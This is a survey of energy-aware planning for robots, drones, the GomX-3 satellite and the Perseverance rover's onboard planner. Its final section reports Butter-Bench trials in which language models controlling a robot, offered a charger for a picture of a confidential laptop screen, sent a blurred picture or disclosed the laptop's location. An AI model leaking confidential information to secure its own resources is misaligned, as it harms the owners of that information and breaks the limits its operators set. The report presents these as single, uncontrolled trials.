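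*Persistification of Robotic Tasks* (Notomista and Egerstedt, 2019) uses a barrier function to keep robots working for much longer than one battery charge. The function keeps the charge between a minimum and a maximum, and has no distance term. The paper models the energy supply as a field, such as sunlight, that recharges a robot wherever the field is strong enough. The robot follows the field's slope to a charging area, so the field must slope towards one wherever the robot may be. A second rule keeps the robot charging until its battery is full, since the barrier function alone would let it leave with little more than the minimum charge. Notomista and Egerstedt tested the method on exploration and surveillance tasks, both in simulation and with wheeled robots.

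Fouad and Beltrame (2021), in *Multi-robot energy autonomy with wind and constrained resources*, include the distance d, but as k·log(d/δ), where δ is the radius of the charging area. They prove that the rule works if k is large enough for the size of the robots' operating area. But the proof does not limit the robot's commands, so near the edge of that area the rule may require a faster return than a real drone can manage.

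The survey *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) describes a remedy for machines with limited power. The designer chooses a fallback manoeuvre, such as flying home at full speed, and defines h as the lowest surplus the machine would reach if it began that manoeuvre now. For the drone in the table, this gives the same formula as before. When obstacles block a straight flight, *Energy Sufficiency in Unknown Environments via Control Barrier Functions* (2023) has the robot return along a path. The controller moves a reference point along the path at a pace that depends on the remaining energy, and the robot follows the point.

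All these rules depend on a correct battery reading and a known way home. They also need an upper bound on the rate of energy use. Notomista and Egerstedt use the rate at full motor power, so any error overestimates consumption. The charger must also be free when the robot arrives.

### Two safe robots and one charger

A second robot can make that last assumption false. Suppose two of the drones above reach a charger together, each with its reserve of 10 units, and the charger serves one at a time. If the first takes 40 seconds to charge and the second uses 1 unit a second hovering while it waits, the second runs out after 10 seconds, even though both drones followed their energy rules.

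*meSch* (Naveed, Dang and colleagues, 2024) shows this failure in a simulation of four drones. Under an earlier method that protects each battery separately, no drone fell below its minimum charge, but all four returned at the same time on two occasions, so all eight charging visits were in conflict.

#### Giving each robot a different reserve

Fouad and Beltrame separate robots' arrivals at a shared charger by changing their reserves. A robot with charge b and reserve R that uses r units a minute arrives in about (b − R)/r minutes. If two robots each have 100 units and use 1 a minute, reserves of 10 and 40 bring them back after 90 and 60 minutes. Each robot watches the robot whose arrival time is closest to its own and adjusts its reserve to keep the two times apart. It never lowers the reserve below a fixed minimum, even if it must give up the separation.

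The team cannot ask for any gap it likes. Let T be the flying time on a full battery down to the minimum reserve, and q the time to recharge as a fraction of T. If all n robots use energy at the same steady rate, the largest gap that Fouad and Beltrame can guarantee is

T(1 + q) / (1 + (2 + q)(n − 1)).

With an hour of flight and a 12-minute recharge, the gap is 22.5 minutes for two robots, 13.3 for three and 9.5 for four. Three robots can therefore each recharge fully before the next arrives, but the formula does not guarantee this for four. The formula is conservative, since one charger could serve six robots in a perfect rota, with each flying for 60 minutes and charging for 12.

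#### Calling one robot back early

Naveed and colleagues leave the reserves alone and send robots home early. Their scheduler sorts the robots by remaining flight time and numbers them from 0. At each decision, it checks that robot k can fly for longer than

time to reach the charger + time to the next decision + k × (charging time + buffer).

If any robot fails this test, robot 0, which has the least time left, returns at once.

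In a test with three real drones, the trip to the charger took 18 seconds, the scheduler ran every 1.5 seconds, and each charging visit was allotted 15 seconds. The tests for robots 1 and 2 therefore required 34.5 and 49.5 seconds of remaining flight time. If all three drones have equal charge, robot 2 fails its test when they have 49.5 seconds left, and robot 0 leaves for the charger. The other two are renumbered 0 and 1, and the next drone leaves when 34.5 seconds remain. The last stays out until it fails an ordinary energy check. The drones leave about 15 seconds apart, but the first two return with charge they could have used.

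In the four-drone simulation, the full method made eight visits with no conflicts or shortages. Without the energy check, there were still no conflicts, but the charge fell below the minimum four times. Two older methods also avoided every conflict, one by adjusting reserves and the other by launching the drones at different times. The new scheduler's advantage is that it can launch all the drones at once and handle realistic flight dynamics. It also works when the charger rides on a moving rover. Each drone then keeps enough extra charge to reach the farthest point where the rover is likely to be. In a simulation with 40 drones, this raised the average charge on return from 3% to 8%.

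These tests assumed that charging was instantaneous, and the 15 seconds were only a buffer. With a half-hour recharge, robot 2 would need more than an hour of flight time to pass its test, and few small drones can fly that long. The method therefore suits stations that swap batteries better than stations that charge them. It also relies on one central computer, and if that computer failed, robots could again arrive too close together. *Adaptive Ergodic Search with Energy-Aware Scheduling for Persistent Multi-Robot Missions* (2025) applies the same tests to teams that search an area continuously.

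### The smallest battery for a team

If there are enough chargers, the designer can look for the smallest battery capacity that works. In *Polynomial-Time Algorithms for Multi-Agent Minimal-Capacity Planning*, Cubuktepe, Blahoudek and Topcu (2021) find this minimum for a team of identical robots that must keep visiting a set of targets. They assume every target is also a reload state. Each robot therefore starts every leg with a full battery and needs enough capacity for the hardest leg of its round, not for the whole round.

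The algorithm has four steps:

1. For every pair of targets, find the smallest capacity with which a robot is certain to get from one to the other. This takes a binary search that runs the consumption MDP algorithm at each trial capacity.
2. Draw a link for each pair, labelled with that capacity.
3. Remove the most expensive links one by one. After each removal, sort the targets into groups within which a robot can still get from any target to any other.
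4. Stop when there are more groups than robots, and restore the last link.

Each robot patrols one group, and the most expensive remaining link is the capacity the team needs.

Suppose there are four targets, A, B, C and D. Crossing the link between A and B requires a capacity of 3, the link between C and D requires 4, the link between B and C requires 9, and every other link requires 12. Removing the links that require 12 leaves all four targets connected. Also removing the link between B and C separates A and B from C and D. A single robot therefore needs a capacity of 9, while two robots, one for each pair, need only 4 each.

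Finding the fastest round is NP-hard, because it includes the travelling salesman problem. The smallest battery is easier to find because only the worst leg counts and a robot may pass through a target more than once. If the robots have fixed starting points, a second algorithm also matches robots to groups and may leave some idle. Both algorithms run in polynomial time.

Cubuktepe and colleagues compared this second algorithm with one that minimises mission time and gives every robot some work. Three underwater vehicles had to visit seven targets on a 16-by-16 grid. With the second algorithm, the vehicles needed a battery capacity of 7 instead of 24, but took an average of 49 steps to visit all the targets instead of 32. Neither time includes queuing, because the model lets any number of vehicles refill at the same target.

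### Monitoring with the fewest robots

A designer may instead fix the battery capacity and minimise the number of robots. *LOMORO* (Lu, Wang and Guo, 2025) does this for drones that watch targets moving along roads and turning at random at junctions. In the main simulation, a drone must look at each target at least every 80 seconds and whenever the target reaches a junction. Each drone can fly for 50 seconds on a full battery and takes 50 seconds to recharge.

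LOMORO gives the first drone as many targets as it can handle while allowing for charging stops, which can charge the battery in steps of one fifth. It then gives the next drone as many of the remaining targets as possible, and continues until every target has a drone. It tries different orders of drones, and replans whenever it predicts that a drone will miss a deadline within the next 30 seconds.

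Lu and colleagues compared LOMORO with four alternatives. The first considers all the targets at once for each drone, and the second plans for the whole fleet as if it were one machine. The third is a version of LOMORO that replans at regular intervals instead of when needed, and the fourth sends each drone to its nearest target.

| Method | Success, 8 targets | Drones, 8 targets | Success, 100 targets | Drones, 100 targets |
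|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOMORO | 100% | 2.81 | 100% | 23.54 |
| All targets at once | 100% | 2.54 | no result in 600 s | – |
| Whole fleet at once | 100% | 2.40 | no result in 600 s | – |
| Regular replanning | 86.7% | 2.90 | 69.5% | 25.18 |
| Nearest target | 63.4% | 3.38 | 33.1% | 41.75 |

LOMORO does not find the minimum number of drones. With 8 targets, it used 17% more than the planner that treats the fleet as one machine. But it is fast, planning for 100 targets in 6.4 seconds. The timing of replanning also mattered, since replanning at regular intervals used slightly more drones and still failed in many cases.

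In a run with 10 targets, drones spent 49.6% of their active time charging, as expected when charging takes as long as flying. The site has three charging stations, and the model does not limit how many drones can use one at the same time. If the 23.5 drones that watch 100 targets also charge for half their time, about 12 are charging at any moment, or four per station. The plan would fail if each station could charge only one drone at a time.

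### Spreading battery wear across a fleet

Warehouse schedulers usually treat the battery as a minimum to respect, and ignore how their decisions affect capacity fade. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fleet-Level Battery-Health-Aware Scheduling for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, include wear in the schedule. Their model has two sources of wear:

- Charging adds wear for every minute it lasts. Fast charging is 2.5 times as fast as standard charging but causes three times as much wear a minute, so a given amount of charge costs 20% more wear.
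- Waiting after a charge adds wear in proportion to the waiting time multiplied by the charge level. A robot should therefore not fill up long before its next job.

The scheduler assigns and orders jobs, and sets when, where and how fast each robot charges. Each charger can serve only one robot at a time. The scheduler minimises a weighted sum of total wear, time spent queuing for chargers, lateness, and the wear on the worst-affected robot. The last term penalises schedules that overuse a few robots.

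Solving the problem exactly takes too long for large fleets, so Li and colleagues split it. A central program chooses the jobs, routes and charger order using a rough energy estimate. A separate program for each robot then calculates exact charge levels and wear. If this shows that the route is impossible, the central program rules it out and tries again.

The table shows results for 4 robots, 40 jobs and 2 chargers.

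| Method | Total wear | Wear on worst robot | Lateness | Solving time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest free robot | 0.214 | 0.102 | 462.7 | 0.7 |
| Energy limits only | 0.137 | 0.079 | 171.4 | 32.1 |
| Wear, but no charger limits | 0.118 | 0.084 | 149.6 | 40.6 |
| Exact solution | 0.093 | 0.057 | 119.2 | 132.2 |
| Split method | 0.098 | 0.060 | 124.5 | 24.8 |

The split method causes 54% less wear than sending the nearest free robot and 28% less than a scheduler that considers only energy limits. But Li and colleagues call these figures "illustrative expected averages", so it is unclear whether they come from actual runs. The energy-only scheduler is also later than the exact one, which is odd because ignoring wear should give it more freedom to be punctual.

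With the weights used in the score, battery wear does little more than break ties between equally punctual schedules. For the split method, the two wear terms contribute about 0.13 to a total score of 132.1, and lateness contributes 124.5. An operator willing to accept more lateness to protect batteries would have to give wear far more weight.

With 12 robots, 120 jobs and 4 chargers, the split method took 169 seconds and scored 4% worse than the exact solution, which took nearly an hour. Its score of 518.7 was slightly better than the 519.4 of the scheduler without charger limits, though that scheduler may produce plans in which two robots need the same charger at once.

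### Carrying materials

A robot's cargo hold is also a store, and a supply point refills it much as a charger refills a battery. In *An Iterative Approach for Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Route Planning with Resource Transportation Uncertainty*, Cardona, Liang and Vasile (2025) plan routes for teams of robots that collect materials and deliver them where they are needed. Some materials are divisible, such as water or sand, and others come in whole pieces, such as bricks. Each type of robot has its own tools and a limited carrying capacity.

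A temporal logic describes the mission as a set of tasks with time limits. Each task specifies a place, a duration, the tools that must be there and the amounts of material to deliver. One example mission requires a spectrometer and 10 grams of mineral at every base for an hour, between 4 and 12 hours after the start.

The robots do not know where the materials are or how much there is. They repeat the mission in rounds and start by assuming that every location is empty. In each round, the planner maximises the expected fraction of the mission completed, plus a bonus for visiting places where the estimates are uncertain. This bonus shrinks by a fifth each round. The robots measure what they find, and a Kalman filter, a standard method for combining noisy measurements, updates the estimates for the next round.

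In a simulation with nine robots, the environment held 50 units of each of two materials, and the tasks required 40 of each. The fraction of tasks completed rose from zero to 100% in seven rounds. Further simulations on grids of up to 8 by 8 cells, with up to 15 robots, also reached 100%. The stocks returned to their original amounts before every round, so a robot could rely on finding the same materials again.

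#### When the source runs out

Real stocks do not refill after a robot takes from them. If two robots each plan to fetch 5 units from a heap of 7, only one can get its full load. Waiting resolves a conflict over a charger, but it does not help here. The planner has to record what remains at each source, which adds another store to the model for every heap. An overestimate of what remains can also ruin a plan already under way. In the method of Cardona and colleagues, a robot that finds less than expected takes what is there, and the team corrects its plan only in the next round.

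#### When the load is heavy

Charging a battery adds almost nothing to its weight, but a full load of cargo can make every move use more charge. Suppose a robot uses 1 unit of charge per kilometre, plus 0.1 units per kilometre for each kilogram it carries. It has to deliver 5 kilograms to a site 2 kilometres down a road and another 5 kilograms to a site 6 kilometres down the same road, then return.

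| Order | Outward and between stops | Return | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near stop first | 2 × 2 + 4 × 1.5 = 10 | 6 × 1 = 6 | 16 |
| Far stop first | 6 × 2 + 4 × 1.5 = 18 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 20 |

Both trips cover 12 kilometres, but a robot with a capacity of 18 can complete only the first. A planner that assigned each road a fixed consumption would treat the two trips as the same.

Weight also means that a full refill is not always best. Suppose a crop-spraying drone has a 20-litre tank, sprays 2 litres a minute and needs a minute to fly between the water point and the field. Its battery lasts 17 minutes. The first trip takes 12 minutes and empties the tank. The remaining 5 minutes leave time for only 3 minutes of spraying, so the drone should take on 6 litres before the second trip. Any extra liquid would use energy to carry and come back unused.

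#### When the hold is full

Unlike a delivery robot, which runs out of cargo, a robot that collects things runs out of free space, and it regains that space by unloading at a depot. It stops work when its hold is full, however much charge it has left, like the lawn mower of Fahrenberg and colleagues when its grass container is full.

Free space therefore fits the consumption model, with the depot as its reload state. But the robot has two such stores, and the fast algorithm of Blahoudek and colleagues handles only one. The planner can include the other in the state, which should be the one with fewer levels, such as a hold for five rock samples. Once the load is part of the state, the amount each move consumes can depend on it too.

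## Results from satellites and rovers

Researchers have tested most of the planners described so far only on paper, in simulation or in short laboratory trials. Two others have managed batteries in space. One ran on the ground and produced schedules for GomX-3, a small Danish satellite, and the other runs on board NASA's Perseverance rover on Mars.

### A satellite with more work than power

GomX-3 weighed 3 kilograms and measured 30 by 10 by 10 centimetres. The company GomSpace built it for the European Space Agency, and the International Space Station released it into orbit on 5 October 2015. Nies, Stenger and colleagues (2018), in *Mastering operational limitations of LEO satellites*, describe how a team from GomSpace and three universities planned its work. ("LEO" stands for low Earth orbit.)

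The satellite tracked aircraft all the time and had three other kinds of job, named after the radio bands they used. In an L-band job, it measured signals from Inmarsat communications satellites. In an X-band job, it tested a new high-speed transmitter by sending data to ground stations in France and French Guiana. In a UHF job, it exchanged data and instructions with GomSpace's base in Denmark.

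| Load | Power (watts) |
|---|---|
| Systems that always run, on average | 3.0 |
| L-band job | 3.9 |
| X-band job | 11.9 |
| UHF transmission | 2.6 |

The battery held 38.5 watt-hours when full. If its charge fell below 40% of capacity, the satellite entered Safe Mode, which switched off everything nonessential and stopped all useful work. A full battery therefore had about 23 watt-hours to spare. Without sunlight, that would run the basic systems for almost eight hours, but would last only about an hour and a half during an X-band job.

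Jobs were possible only at certain times, such as when a ground station was in view. L-band and X-band jobs required the satellite to point in different directions, so they could not overlap. The satellite could communicate over UHF while pointing in any direction. The schedules at first allowed 10 minutes to prepare for each L-band or X-band job, but from February 2016 the engineers wanted 30 minutes before an L-band job. They also wanted about two X-band jobs for every L-band job, because the satellite needed that much X-band time to send down the data it had collected.

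### From a draft schedule to a safe one

The team modelled the satellite as a network of priced timed automata. A timed automaton is a diagram of states and moves with clocks that control when each move is possible. In the priced version, moves and waiting can add to a running cost. Each kind of job had its own automaton, and others represented the battery, the sun and the direction the satellite pointed. The cost was a penalty for unused job opportunities.

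UPPAAL CORA, a program that finds the path through such a model that minimizes a given quantity, then produced a schedule. The model represented the battery as a single tank. Whenever the load changed, the battery automaton multiplied the previous load by its duration and updated the charge. If the updated charge was below the chosen minimum, the automaton moved to a "depletion" state that it could not leave.

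Even a 24-hour schedule involved too many possibilities for an exhaustive search, so the team added several rules to reduce them:

- Take every available job when the battery is nearly full, because it has no room for more solar energy anyway.
- Discard a schedule as soon as it drains the battery.
- Never exceed a set total load.
- Do an L-band job before the two X-band jobs that send down its data.

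In one test, the search took 31 times as long without the rule about drained batteries and 33 times as long without the load limit. Without the load limit, UPPAAL CORA also found a schedule with a 7% lower penalty, by running UHF contacts at the same time as other jobs. A tank model does not account for the fact that a real battery delivers less of its charge under such heavy loads.

The team therefore checked each draft schedule with the kinetic battery model, which separates available from bound charge. To allow for uncertainty, the check started with a range of possible charge levels, most of them close to the expected one, and added random variation to every load. As the program worked through the schedule, it added up the probability that the battery had run too low. Its approximations could overstate this risk but not understate it.

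If the risk was too high, the program ruled out the draft and used UPPAAL CORA to generate another with the same penalty. Two schedules that look equally good for a tank can carry different risks for a real battery, so this often avoided giving up any jobs. The team raised the minimum charge slightly and started again only when no equally good schedule was left. GomSpace then sent the satellite a list of job opportunities, each marked "take" or "skip".

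Each schedule covered one to three days, because orbit predictions were accurate for only a few days. The team also required a minimum charge at the end of each schedule, so that the next one would not start with a nearly empty battery.

### Three schedules in orbit

Nies and colleagues report three representative runs. The "planning minimum" in the table is the charge below which the tank model rejected a schedule.

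| Start | Hours | Starting charge | Planning minimum | Lowest predicted charge | Predicted risk | Times in Safe Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 November 2015 | 24 | 85% | 40% | 40.3% | about 19.3% | 2 |
| 14 February 2016 | 36 | 90% | 55% | 69.0% | below 10⁻⁵⁰ | 0 |
| 20 March 2016 | 60 | 90% | 55% | 55.9% | below 1% | 0 |

The November schedule included four L-band jobs, one X-band job and five UHF contacts. In the tank model, the charge stayed just above the limit, but the kinetic model gave a risk of almost one in five that it would fall below. The satellite briefly entered Safe Mode twice. This is consistent with the kinetic model's estimate, though Nies and colleagues also suspected that their figures for the satellite's energy use were wrong. For the later runs, GomSpace asked for a planning minimum of 55%, which left a margin of 15 percentage points.

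GomX-3 recorded its battery's voltage, while the model predicted its charge. The two are not directly comparable, but they tend to rise and fall together, so the team rescaled both and compared the shapes of the curves. In November the curves matched closely. In February they began to drift apart around 3 p.m. on the first day, with the battery in better condition than predicted. GomSpace's engineers traced the difference to an error in the power figures they had supplied. With corrected figures, the March curves matched for about 18 hours and then drifted apart more slowly than in February. The remaining drift probably arose because the model was deliberately cautious, assuming the longest possible turning times and less solar power than the satellite was likely to get.

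A risk "below 10⁻⁵⁰" covers only the random variation in the model. As the February error shows, an engineer's mistake in the input is far more likely than that, and the model cannot account for it.

Three runs are too few to test whether the predicted risks were accurate. Nies and colleagues judged that the automatic schedules allowed more experiments than manual ones, with fewer mistakes, less work and a lower risk of depletion, but they give no figures for the comparison.

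### Feedback, ageing and the next satellites

A schedule made days ahead depends on a good estimate of the starting charge. *Battery-aware scheduling in low orbit* (Bisgaard, Gerhardt and colleagues, 2019), a later account of the project, discusses using the current and voltage measured in orbit to continue scheduling from one period to the next.

The battery model also needs updating as the battery wears out. In laboratory tests of the type of cell used in GomX-3, capacity fell very slowly for about 130 full cycles, after which the loss per cycle was up to five times as high. The drone study by Zhao and colleagues assumed a constant loss of 0.2% per recharge, which would miss such a change. A planner that estimated wear from the first hundred cycles would underestimate it later in the mission.

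GomSpace's next mission, GOMX-4, was a pair of satellites launched in February 2018. Juan Fraire, Gilles Nies and others then applied the same battery model to a hypothetical constellation based on GOMX-4. The main decision became when satellites should relay data to each other or to the ground, rather than which experiments to run. A relay uses energy on both satellites, so a short route may depend on the satellite with the least charge. Nies and colleagues expected automation to become essential for large constellations, because operators could not balance power and data by hand for hundreds of satellites.

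### Planning a rover's day from Earth

Perseverance has a nuclear generator that runs day and night, but the rover uses more power than the generator supplies just by being awake. It therefore sleeps for parts of the Martian day, or sol, to recharge. Sleep works like a charging station that is available anywhere, as long as the rover has no other activity to carry out at the time.

After Perseverance landed in February 2021, engineers on Earth decided in advance when each activity would start. They had to predict how long each one would last and how much energy it would use. Both depended on the weather, because the rover must warm its motors and instruments before using them, which takes longer and uses more energy on a cold morning. An underestimate could drain the battery or make the rover miss a later activity, so the engineers assumed cold conditions and slow progress and then added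 a margin.

This caution wasted energy in two ways. First, it made plans look too demanding, so the team left out activities that the rover could have managed. *The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025) gives an example from Curiosity, an earlier rover operated in the same way. On its 1,170th sol, its planners dropped one activity and shortened some weather measurements because the predicted charge was too low. Second, when an activity finished early, the rover used energy staying awake until the next one was due.

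In 2007, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) proposed an onboard scheduler called CASPER for the rovers Spirit and Opportunity, but the mission did not adopt it. Work on Perseverance's onboard planner began in 2016, and it took over scheduling on 5 October 2023.

### How the rover uses its battery reading

Engineers still choose the activities. For each one, they specify when it may start, how much energy it should use, which other activities it depends on, and whether it is mandatory or optional. They also set the limits that the rover must respect:

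- a minimum charge, which the battery must not fall below at any point
- a maximum charge, if they want one
- a handover charge, which must be left when the next plan takes over
- a maximum power draw at any moment.

The planner starts with an estimate of the battery's current charge and projects the level forward, using a constant rate of change for each period of sleep, heating or work. For each activity, it finds the start times that keep every projection within its limits, picks one, and adds any heating and waking time the activity needs.

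Perseverance's planner models the battery as a tank with a minimum and a maximum level. According to *Simple Planner on Mars2020* (Moffi, Chien and colleagues, 2024), the rover makes a new schedule about 15 times a sol, each time from a new battery reading. Errors therefore have less time to build up, so a simple model does less harm on Perseverance than it would have on GomX-3.

The planner places activities one at a time and never goes back to move one. Suppose the rover has 10 units of energy above its minimum, and three optional activities use 6, 5 and 5. If the planner places the 6-unit activity first, neither of the others fits, although the rover could have done both instead. Engineers can influence the result by changing the order in which the planner considers the activities.

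In return, the method is fast and predictable. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) gives a formula in which the planner's computing effort grows with the cube of the number of activities, and JPL's engineers proved that the planner always stops. Both properties matter because the planner shares a 133-megahertz processor with about 90 other tasks. In the first year, it took 6 seconds on average to produce a schedule.

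Small changes do not require a new schedule. A separate program checks about once a second whether the rover can start its next activity early or has to delay it, and cancels any activity that would start too late. The planner makes a new schedule after a larger change, such as an activity failing or finishing much earlier than expected.

If heating takes less time than predicted, the rover can start its drive early. If the drive also finishes early, the rover can move on to the next observation, and then either do an optional activity or go to sleep. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner* (Waldram, 2025) gives a minimum charge of 40% for drives. Engineers can now allow a longer drive than their cautious predictions would support, because the rover can stop if its actual charge gets too low.

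The planner cannot change communication times, and it operates under the same automatic safeguards that protect the rover from human mistakes. JPL added further monitors for the battery. The mission also left some features switched off, including the planner's ability to track remaining data storage, which engineers decided would save too little to be worth the effort.

#### When the battery is full

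When the rover's battery is full, the hardware can send surplus power through resistors, which turn it into heat. In the terms used earlier, the battery has a saturating bound. The planner, however, treats 99.999% charge as a strict bound, so as the battery approaches that level, the planner keeps the rover's computer awake to stop the charge from rising.

Staying awake avoids burning off power in the resistors, but it uses more than the surplus. Waldram notes that the battery ends up lower than if the rover had slept and let the resistors burn off the surplus. In this case, a strict bound leads to a worse plan than a saturating one.

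The battery's capacity also limits how much energy the planner can save. If the rover finishes early and recharges fully before its next task, any further savings are lost. The engineers' cautious model makes this worse because it predicts a lower charge than the rover has, which leaves energy unused. Waldram suggests more accurate power models, more optional activities, and letting the battery run lower so that it has more room to recharge.

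### What the planner has saved

The clearest saving came shortly after the planner took over, when Perseverance failed to collect rock samples on sols 942 and 947. The planner shut the rover down after each failure, whereas the old system would have kept it awake for the rest of the time set aside for sampling. Moffi and colleagues put the saving at about 1,000 watt-hours, or nearly 40% of the battery's charge. The rover could try again on the next sol instead of recharging.

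The planner had also added nearly 800 metres of driving by late 2024, with gains of up to 75 metres on a single drive. This was roughly 6% of the about 13 kilometres that Perseverance drove under the planner up to January 2025.

Chien estimated the effect on science by counting optional activities, which the rover does only if it has time and energy to spare. Over more than 300 sols, it completed 96% of them, which increased the number of activities by about 7.7%. Chien calls this analysis informal, and it may overstate the benefit because engineers might have fit some of these activities into a conventional plan. It also leaves out a gain Chien considers more valuable. The rover needs fewer sols for recharging, so it finishes a series of tasks sooner. Before landing, a JPL analysis predicted that the planner would shorten the main mission by about 70 sols.

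*First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (Aerospace America, October 2026) reported that science productivity rose by more than 10%. This is larger than Chien's 7.7%, but the two figures are not directly comparable because Chien's counts only optional activities. Any such figure also depends on what Perseverance would have done without the planner. That is hard to establish, because there is no identical rover operating without it, and the terrain and the scientists' aims have changed since 2023. The energy saved after the failed samples is easier to judge, because the old plan would have fixed how long the rover stayed awake.

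The planner can also improve the quality of the data. The SHERLOC instrument gives better measurements within a narrow temperature range, and engineers used to overheat it to make sure it was warm enough. The planner can start heating later on a warm day. In another case, the rover filmed dust devils two hours earlier than planned, at a better time for seeing them.

By March 2025, the team had filed 25 problem reports on the new planning system, including its tools on Earth, and six of them involved failed activities. None of the problems forced the mission to return to the old method. JPL had reduced the risk by introducing the system gradually. In the first trial on Mars, the planner controlled the rover for about 30 minutes and ran only dummy activities. After the full launch, it could at first change the timing of activities but not their order. Engineers later added reordering, optional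 activities and longer drives.

Chien (2026) said in a talk, also called *Trusted AI on Mars*, that the planner had run the rover for more than 700 sols by December 2025. In October 2026, Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026) wrote in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars* that it had significantly reduced the rover's idle time. The planner's savings should matter more as the mission continues, because the output of the rover's nuclear generator falls every year.

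### Rovers that must stop to cool down

JPL's next rovers have to manage heat as well as charge. CADRE is a project to send three small solar-powered rovers to the Moon to map an area together and study the ground beneath it with radar. Their planner, MEXEC, uses the same code to project resource levels as the planner on Perseverance.

Around midday, the lunar surface can reach about 114 °C, and a working rover adds heat of its own. NASA's solution is for the rovers to work and sleep in cycles of about half an hour. While they sleep, they lose heat through radiators and recharge their batteries. They then wake together, compare their condition and choose a leader for the next period.

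Heat, like cargo, takes up a limited capacity. It builds up while the rover works, and the rover has to stop when it reaches the limit. Sleeping cools the rover and recharges its battery at the same time. A bigger battery would not let a rover work longer if heat is what stops it. Staggering the rovers' sleep would not help the team either, since they have to take some measurements together.

In December 2024, Moffi and colleagues expected CADRE to fly in late 2025. Intuitive Machines, whose lander is to carry the rovers, later moved the flight to the second half of 2026.

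### Language models with a low battery

GomX-3 and Perseverance rely on explicit limits and calculated charge levels. In some other robots, a large language model chooses actions based on written instructions, camera images and sensor readings. The AI testing company Andon Labs tested this approach in *Butter-Bench* (October 2025), where language models controlled a robot vacuum cleaner in an office. The tasks were parts of fetching butter for someone. The best model completed 40% of them on average, while people who controlled the same robot remotely completed 95%.

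The best-known incident happened outside the scored tasks. Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from 2024, was controlling the robot when the battery ran low and the robot repeatedly failed to dock with its charger. The model then wrote pages of jokes and dramatic passages about an existential crisis. When Andon Labs put Claude Opus 4.1, from August 2025, in a similar situation, the model began writing in capital letters but produced nothing as extreme.

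Andon Labs also tested whether a low battery could make a model break a rule. It offered the model a charger in return for a picture of a confidential laptop screen. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture, though it was so blurred that the model may not have recognised the content as confidential. GPT-5 refused to send one but revealed where the laptop was. These were single trials without a comparison at full charge, so they do not establish that the low battery caused the behaviour. Both models date from August 2025, so the results are also poor evidence about models released since.

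An unreliable dock would also be a problem for a formal planner. Suppose each docking attempt uses 1 unit of charge and may fail, leaving the robot where it was. In a consumption MDP, the minimum safe level must cover the worst case, in which every attempt fails. No finite level is enough, so the algorithm would report before the robot set out that this charger cannot guarantee its safety. If the designer can assume that docking never fails more than three times in a row, 4 units are enough for docking. The robot should then leave for its charger while it still has enough charge for the journey plus those 4 units.
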